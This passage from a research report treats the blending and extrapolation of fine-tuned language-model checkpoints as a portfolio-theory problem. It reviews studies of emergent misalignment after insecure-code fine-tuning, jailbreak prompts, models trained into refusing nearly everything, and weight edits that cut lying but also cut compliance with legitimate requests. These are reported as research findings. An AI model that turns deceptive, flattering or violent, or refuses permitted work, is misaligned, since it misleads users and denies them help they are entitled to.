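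Their results for Qwen2.5-7B show that "basin" can be a loose description, because the model's coding score declined gradually before it collapsed. The score started at 88%, slipped to 74% when random changes to a typical weight reached 0.004, and then fell to 11% at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. The mathematics score stayed at 84% for changes of up to 0.0015. Chen and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong marking doesn't fully explain the basins, because inside them the model often reworded its answers and still reached the correct result.

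Most of this evidence is about random directions, but the line between two fine-tuned checkpoints isn't random. Chen and colleagues also followed lines from an original model towards fine-tuned versions of it. The basin was wide when the fine-tuning data was similar to the original training data, and narrower with steeper sides when the data was a general set of instructions. Safety collapsed quickly on the line towards a version trained on harmful data, while mathematics and coding were unaffected. They found no basin when they searched for the most damaging direction.

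They also prove a limit on how quickly safety can change, for a model with random noise added to its weights. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the noisy model is safe with probability p, then moving the weights a total distance d leaves it safe with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise blurs any cliff, so the average over noisy models has no jumps. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found that p was at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With p = 0.9, the guarantee falls to 50% once d reaches about 0.004. The noise itself moves the model's roughly 7 billion weights a total distance of about 250, so the theorem covers only a tiny part of the region in which the model is usually safe.

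### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may start to recommend violence. This effect, called emergent misalignment, can appear abruptly.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They saved checkpoints during training and had a judge score how each one completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a friend. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the insecure-code and secure-code versions scored about the same for the first 8 of 40 training steps. By step 8, the insecure-code version had learned 93% of the coding task. Its score then fell sharply and ended about 3 points lower on a ten-point scale.

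Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average. On a straight line between the scores of the first and last models, a model with 93% of the skill would also have 93% of the misalignment, so stopping early does far better. Stopping early also takes little extra work, and a blend of the first and last models would have to match its results to be efficient.

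These results track changes over training steps rather than over λ, and training usually follows a curved path through the weights, while λ follows a straight line. The timing of the changes is also uncertain. With only about eight checkpoints per run, a fast but smooth change can look like a jump, and a small early change may not be statistically significant.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports the effects of fine-tuning GPT-4o on data with different shares of incorrect answers. With 10% incorrect, technical performance and safety were both much worse than in the original model, and misalignment rose rapidly as the share grew. Changing a data mixture is closer to changing μ than λ, so harm can rise sharply across retrained models too. In this case there was no trade-off, because the original model was better on both performance and safety.

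*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical about sudden transitions. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice in alternating phases. Misalignment spiked soon after the risky training began, and just 40 safe examples seemed to remove it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first phase of training but not in later ones, so it did not reliably predict the model's behaviour.

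They also point out that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure. Like many others, they counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A model whose typical alignment score drifts from 35 to 25 would seem to change suddenly under this rule.

### Results that differ by type of prompt

An average over all prompts can rise while the average for one type of prompt falls. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) studied language models whose answers pass through a safety filter. They trained the models to give answers that the filter could confidently classify as either safe or unsafe, then tested the model and filter together. A judge rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harm from 0 to 3. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after this training; jailbreak prompts are worded to get around a model's safeguards.

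| Prompts | Share of prompts | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38% | 3.55 → 3.61 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Harmful | 11% | 2.87 → 2.69 | 0.42 → 0.09 |
| Jailbreak | 51% | 2.07 → 2.12 | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| All | 100% | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.04 |

Overall, the trained model was less harmful and slightly more helpful than the original, though the gain in helpfulness was not statistically significant. It was less helpful on harmful prompts. If these had made up more than about a quarter of the prompts, it would have been less helpful on average, and so no longer better than the original on both measures.

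This fall may not be a loss. The judge rated helpfulness without considering safety, so refusing a dangerous request earned the lowest score. Someone who doesn't count help with a crime as capability would leave those prompts out of the helpfulness score, and the trained model would then look better.

Whether harm rises or falls can depend on the choice of prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took their unsafe prompts from several collections. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model to prompts from one collection, but more to prompts from another.

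Different kinds of harm can also change by different amounts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The usual single measure, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions, tracked the average change across the eight behaviours fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with exactly the same share, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the standard questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18.

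Their figures include a real case in which the average and the worst category give opposite rankings of two models. Averaged over the 13 datasets, misbehaviour rose much less in Gemma-4-31B (0.079) than in Qwen3-32B (0.197). But deception, the worst-affected behaviour in both models, rose more in Gemma (0.425) than in Qwen (0.334).

The scale contributes to this result. Domingues and colleagues divide each increase by the largest increase possible, so a rise in deception from 60% to 77% of answers counts as 0.425. This gives increases in already common behaviours, such as deception, more weight than they would have in an average of the raw increases.

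### When incompetence looks like safety

A model that can no longer answer properly may seem safer than it is. Ball and Haupt trained their smallest model, with half a billion weights, using only the signal from the safety filter. Its average harm fell from 0.27 to 0.01, tying with Gemma for the lowest in that experiment. But it had learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on benign prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Peng and colleagues found a different version of this problem when testing the Llama 2 base model with the chat model's instructions. The base model often repeated the instructions, which contain cautious language, and the test counted this as refusing.

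Harm measures can also count incompetent answers as harmful. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, the judge marked single-letter answers as unsafe. Peng and colleagues' most heavily altered models produced gibberish, which a search for refusal phrases would count as harmful.

Plotting capability against safety exposes a model that refuses everything, as long as the capability test includes ordinary requests, but it doesn't always expose a model that has lost the ability to write. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-4B on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy rose from 78% to 87% and its rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. Much of this apparent trade-off may reflect lost writing ability, because this was one of the tasks that led to the single-letter answers.

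They recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, alongside safety scores. This would help catch the gibberish and the single letters, but not a fluent refusal or a repeated instruction. To catch those, an engineer also has to check how the model responds to harmless requests.

Domingues and colleagues leave incoherent answers out of their misbehaviour scores and flag any model whose capability falls by more than five points. Ministral-3-14B, the model most affected by fine-tuning, lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability but was far less misaligned, which suggests incompetence isn't the whole explanation.

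Leaving out incoherent answers creates another problem, because the remaining answers may not be typical. In Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning reduced the share of coherent answers by about 27 percentage points. If two blends give incoherent answers to different prompts, their harm scores also cover different questions. An engineer comparing blends could instead keep every prompt and count an incoherent answer as harmless but also as a failure of capability. A blend that stops making sense would then score lower on capability even if it scored higher on safety.

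## Choosing the two checkpoints and going beyond them

Two-fund separation assumes that both funds are efficient, and it lets an investor combine them in any proportions that add up to 1, including negative ones. Most experiments on blending models instead use whatever checkpoints single-reward training produces, efficient or not, and keep λ between 0 and 1. Researchers who chose the checkpoints more carefully, or let λ go outside that range, found models that ordinary blending had not produced.

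### Why a specialist can be a poor fund

A checkpoint with the highest possible score on one reward is efficient, unless another model ties with it on that reward and does better on the other. Near-ties are likely because a network has billions of weights, and many settings of them can give almost the same capability score but differ in safety. Training for capability alone could end at any of these settings. Giving safety even a small share of the training reward would favour the safer ones, with almost no loss of capability.

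Training on a single reward also makes it easier for a model to exploit that reward's flaws. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained question-answering models on a reward for factual accuracy alone, and on mixtures of that reward with others. The model trained on the single reward drifted from its starting point faster and soon reached the KL divergence at which training stopped. The models trained on mixtures gave more factual answers, even though factuality counted for less in their training. Xie and colleagues think the reward models partly corrected one another's mistakes. The models trained on mixtures also did better on the other rewards, so the factuality specialist was inefficient.

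### Bone Soup

Their method, Bone Soup, replaces the specialists with "backbone" models:

1. Form one mixed reward per objective. It gives a share β to that objective and splits the rest equally among the others.
2. Train one backbone on each mixed reward.
3. For a given user, find the combination of mixed rewards that reproduces the user's importances, and merge the backbones in the same proportions.

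With two rewards, a user who gives the second an importance of μ gets the blend with

λ = (μ + β − 1)/(2β − 1).

If β is 0.6, a user who cares equally about both rewards gets a coefficient of 0.5 on each backbone. A user who cares only about the second reward gets 3 on the second backbone and −2 on the first. Every user with μ below 0.4 or above 0.6 needs a negative coefficient on one of the backbones.

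Xie and colleagues motivate this with two rewards that depend on two weights, x and y:

R₁ = −(x−1)² − (y−1)² and R₂ = −(x−3)² − 4(y+1)².

The table shows several models for a user who cares equally about both rewards.

| Model | Weights | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −2.600 |
| Half of each specialist | (2, 0) | −3.500 |
| Best blend of the specialists, λ = 0.71 | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.857 |
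| Half of each backbone, β = 0.6 | (2, −0.58) | −2.601 |

The backbones perform almost perfectly here. But more than two thirds of the specialists' loss comes from setting λ equal to μ, and an engineer could avoid this by searching over λ. Both specialists are efficient in this example, so the remaining loss comes from the curved path of best weights, not from poor endpoints.

The backbones do worse for users with extreme preferences. For someone who cares only about R₁, the formula gives the weights (1, 0.06), which score −0.87 on R₁, while the specialist scores 0.

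### How far apart the checkpoints should be

Any two different efficient funds will do for an investor, however close together they are. For models, the distance matters because the line has to approximate a curve. Suppose the two checkpoints are the best models for importances μ₁ and μ₂, and λ rises in proportion to μ, as in Bone Soup. If the curve bends gently and steadily, the line misses the best weights for μ by a distance proportional to

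|(μ − μ₁)(μ − μ₂)|.

For two specialists, at 0 and 1, this product is 0.25 in the middle and zero at the ends. For backbones at 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.01 in the middle but 0.24 at the ends. Backbones at 0.15 and 0.85 keep it below 0.13 everywhere. That roughly halves the worst miss and cuts the worst loss in reward to about a quarter, because the loss grows with the square of the miss.

Large coefficients also magnify the random error from training. If the errors in two checkpoints are independent and each have variance 1, an equal blend has an error variance of 0.5. With coefficients of 3 and −2, the variance is 9 + 4 = 13. This is another reason not to place the checkpoints too close together.

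Nie and colleagues use two checkpoints with β = 0.9 in their traffic simulator, SAGE. They derive the same formula for λ when both rewards fall equally fast in every direction. Blends with λ between 0 and 1 are then exactly optimal for any μ from 1 − β to β. This implies that a β closer to 0.5 covers a narrower range of users, although Nie and colleagues say it covers a wider one.

### Bone Soup against rewarded soups

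Xie and colleagues tried β values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, using a fifth of the usual training for each, and kept the best. They scored each method by the area it covered, as Karouzos and Aletras did, and a larger area is better. The first three rows below are for Llama-2 7B, and the last three are for a smaller model, T5-large, on question answering.

| Trade-off | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soup |
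|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Factual and relevant | 0.28 | not tested | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant | 0.82 | not tested | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete | 0.17 | not tested | 0.20 |

Bone Soup beat rewarded soups in all six comparisons. A method that puts the desired rewards in the prompt did even better on summaries, at 1.23, but scored only 0.45 on helpfulness and harmlessness.

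Using mixed rewards seems to matter more than which mixture is chosen. Xie and colleagues tried eight other sets of mixed rewards on the question-answering tasks, and all of them beat rewarded soups. The coefficients matter more than the choice of mixture. When they merged the backbones with λ = μ, which rules out negative coefficients, the results were worse than rewarded soups on one of the three trade-offs and only slightly better on the other two. This makes sense because blends of two similar models can't vary much.

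The question-answering results also show directly that the specialists blended in rewarded soups were inefficient, and therefore poor funds. Xie and colleagues extrapolated from the backbones to the extremes and obtained models that beat the specialists on both rewards.

The backbones' contribution to the helpfulness and harmlessness result is harder to determine. Bone Soup improved its frontier with a final step that pushes the merged model further from the starting model, and rewarded soups had no such step. Xie and colleagues also used reward models and GPT-4 as judges instead of human raters, so a gain could partly reflect better exploitation of the reward models.

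### Negative holdings

Negative coefficients are routine in portfolio theory. In *Impossible Frontiers*, Brennan and Lo (2008) studied how often an investor can avoid negative holdings. They call a frontier impossible if every efficient portfolio on it sells at least one asset short.

With two assets, this happens only in the unusual case where the asset with the lower expected return is also the riskier one and the correlation between the two exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With three assets, it can happen under ordinary conditions. In one of their examples, the expected returns are 10%, 14% and 18%, and the standard deviations are 15%, 20% and 25%, so the assets with higher expected returns are also riskier. The middle asset has a correlation of 0.65 with each of the others, which are almost uncorrelated with each other.

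No efficient portfolio in this example has only positive holdings. The least risky one holds 109% in the first asset, −59% in the second and 50% in the third. Shorting the second asset cancels risk that it shares with the other two. As the investor aims for a higher return, the short position in the second asset shrinks, and it disappears at an expected return of 18.42%. By then the investor is already short 5.23% in the first asset, and that position grows as the target return rises further.

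For larger numbers of assets, Brennan and Lo fix the expected returns and draw the covariance matrix at random. They prove that the probability of an impossible frontier approaches 1 as the number of assets grows, whether they draw the matrices uniformly or centre them on standard models of returns. For one natural class of distributions, they expect nearly an eighth of the assets to be short in every efficient portfolio. They also find impossible frontiers in estimates from daily and monthly returns on US stocks.

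This is hard to reconcile with the capital asset pricing model, because the market portfolio has only positive holdings and so can't lie on an impossible frontier. A defender of the model could reply that expected returns and covariances aren't random, because the price of a share nobody wants to hold falls until its expected return attracts buyers. Brennan and Lo accept that some combinations of returns and covariances fit the model, but these are so rare when there are many assets that a small estimation error would make the frontier look impossible.

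A network's individual weights can already be negative, so the closest equivalent to a ban on short sales is a rule that every checkpoint must have a positive coefficient. Suppose one update teaches a model to code but also to flatter, and another teaches it only to flatter. The best combination for a model that codes without flattering adds the first update and subtracts the second, which interpolation cannot do. An engineer with dozens of overlapping checkpoints would probably want to subtract some of them. Subtraction should help less when updates have little in common, and the separate runs in WARP produced nearly perpendicular updates.

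### Extrapolating from the starting model

The simplest form of extrapolation uses a single fine-tuned checkpoint and the model it started from. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) calls this ExPO. If θ₀ is the model before alignment training and θ₁ the model after it, the new weights are

(1+α)θ₁ − αθ₀, with α above 0.

This needs no training. The engineer only has to tune α, and one graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough to do that for a model with 7 billion weights. The paper reports improvements to ready-made models of several sizes. The final step in Bone Soup is the same operation, with α between 0.1 and 0.5.

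In portfolio terms, using ExPO is like borrowing cash to buy more of one fund. If it raises the reward, then for someone who cares only about reward, training stopped too early or the KL penalty was too strong. ExPO can't correct a poor mix of capability and safety, because it only moves the model further in the direction that training took.

SAGE extrapolates with two checkpoints. Nie and colleagues start from a base, such as one of the checkpoints or a blend, and add multiples of both updates:

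θ = θ_base + φ₁Δ₁ + φ₂Δ₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that fine-tuning for danger and for realism made to the pre-trained model. This produced paths with a higher reward for danger and a lower penalty for unrealistic driving than the interpolated frontier. The blends on that part of the frontier were therefore inefficient by these measures, even though they had beaten the chord and other ways of mixing the two models.

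Nie and colleagues compare the extra step to further training, since each update roughly follows the slope of its own reward. They also tried moving λ outside the range from 0 to 1, and the rewards dropped sharply. The formula for λ may explain the drop. With β = 0.9, a blend with λ = 1.125 already suits a user who cares only about danger. At λ = 1.5, μ would be 1.3, so the blend would suit someone who gives realism an importance of −0.3 and wants unrealistic driving. Moving λ outside the range subtracts one checkpoint to add more of the other, whereas adding both updates subtracts only the starting model.

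The same is true of MergeAlign. In both cases, some of the gain may come from restoring the strength the updates lose in an ordinary blend.

### Training on a linearised model

Extrapolation is safe for an investor because the formulas for return and variance hold at any distance. A network is close to linear in its weights only for small changes. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by training on a linearised version of the model:

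f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δ.

Here f is the model's output for input x, θ₀ is its original weights and Δ is the update. J(x) lists how fast each output changes with each weight at θ₀. Training adjusts only Δ and leaves θ₀ fixed. The output is exactly linear in Δ, so combining two updates is the same as combining their effects on the logits. This removes the error that the Taylor expansion gave for ordinary weight blending.

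Erdogan applied this to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights, using DPO to train one update for helpfulness and another for less verbose answers. Each update used 6,000 preference pairs. For comparison, Erdogan also trained two ordinary DPO checkpoints and combined their updates in the same ways. A separate reward model scored answers to 100 prompts for helpfulness (higher is better) and verbosity (lower is better).

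The three sweeps differ in their coefficients on helpfulness and brevity. In Convex, the two coefficients add up to 1, which is ordinary interpolation. In Affine, the helpfulness coefficient stays at 1 while the brevity coefficient rises from 0 to 1. Affine-2 also keeps the helpfulness coefficient at 1 but raises the brevity coefficient to 5. The table shows part of Affine-2, with helpfulness first in each pair and verbosity second.

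| Coefficient on brevity | Ordinary updates | Linearised updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3, 49.5 | 51.8, 55.1 |
| 1 | 50.9, 50.1 | 56.6, 59.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.1, 46.9 | 57.1, 57.3 |
| 2 | 39.2, 24.4 | 55.8, 51.7 |
| 3 | 33.3, 12.0 | 51.7, 37.1 |
| 4 | 32.9, 10.6 | 47.8, 27.0 |
| 5 | 33.1, 10.0 | 44.7, 20.6 |

With ordinary updates, raising the coefficient on brevity from 1.5 to 2 cut helpfulness by 11 points and verbosity by 22. With linearised updates, verbosity never changed by more than 8 points for a 0.5 step in the coefficient. They also gave a better trade-off. At a coefficient of 4.5, the linearised model scored 46.6 on helpfulness with a verbosity of 24.3, while the ordinary model scored 39.2 at almost the same verbosity. The linearised updates were larger overall than the ordinary ones, so these results weren't due to smaller updates.

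A second measure was how often the model gave the more helpful of two answers a higher probability. With ordinary updates, this accuracy deteriorated much earlier, falling from 80% to 45%, worse than guessing, by the time the coefficient on brevity reached 0.3. With linearised updates, it stayed between 74% and 80% throughout Affine-2.

In the linearised model, each of the eleven Convex blends did worse on both helpfulness and verbosity than at least one of two Affine-2 settings, with brevity at 1.5 and at 2. By these scores, every interpolated model was inefficient, including the two endpoints.

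This doesn't contradict the exact result for mixing output probabilities. Coefficients of 1 and 2 add up to 3, which for ideal specialists corresponds to a KL penalty a third as strong as the original. Someone whose objective includes the original penalty might still prefer an interpolated model.

The scores are noisy, though. All three sweeps include the ordinary model with coefficients of 1 and 0, and its helpfulness is 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3. The linearised model with both coefficients at 1 appears twice, with helpfulness scores almost five points apart, and some of the margins over the Convex blends are smaller than that. The collapse of the ordinary updates is more convincing because it persists across all seven settings from 2 to 5.

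The linearised updates didn't reach the whole frontier either. The shortest answers came from ordinary updates with large coefficients, and those answers were much less helpful. Linearised training also took about 3.5 hours per objective instead of 2.5. More importantly for this report, neither axis measures safety. A small model's answers may get shorter as the coefficient rises, but the same method may not make it steadily less harmful. Erdogan names larger models and a safety objective as future work.

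### Strengthening a single edit

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, do measure harm as they strengthen a change to the weights. They ask a model for a bad behaviour, such as lying, and for its good counterpart, and record which parts of the network are more active for the bad one. They then select the 4% of weights in each matrix that contribute most to the difference and multiply them by 1 + α. Setting α to −1 makes these weights zero, and values below −1 reverse their signs.

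The edited models lie on the straight line through the original model and one without the selected weights, with λ = −α. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues searched up to λ = 1.25 for lying and 1.5 for sexist answers, so their search included extrapolation beyond the model without those weights. Stronger edits changed the behaviour more but also raised perplexity on ordinary text, and the researchers rejected any setting that raised perplexity by more than 15%.

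Within that limit, the edits reduced the share of sexist answers to prompts requesting them from 57.9% to 24.3%, averaged over five models. Perplexity rose by 4% to 14%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.5 to 5.4 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting within the limit avoided sexist answers 82.5% of the time in validation, compared with 12.5% for activation steering, which changes the network's internal signals while it runs. On one model, Phi-4-mini, an instruction to answer fairly worked slightly better than the edit, at 97.5% compared with 95%.

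These frontiers contain the best settings that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried for each method. The researchers didn't compare the edits with fine-tuning, which might avoid as many sexist answers with less damage.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect some of the damage. The edit against lying made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, mostly because they corrected the facts instead. Extrapolating the other way was much less effective. Multiplying the selected weights by 4 made Llama-3.1-8B lie only about 12 points more often, but it raised perplexity by 20% and lowered accuracy on neutral questions by 7 points.
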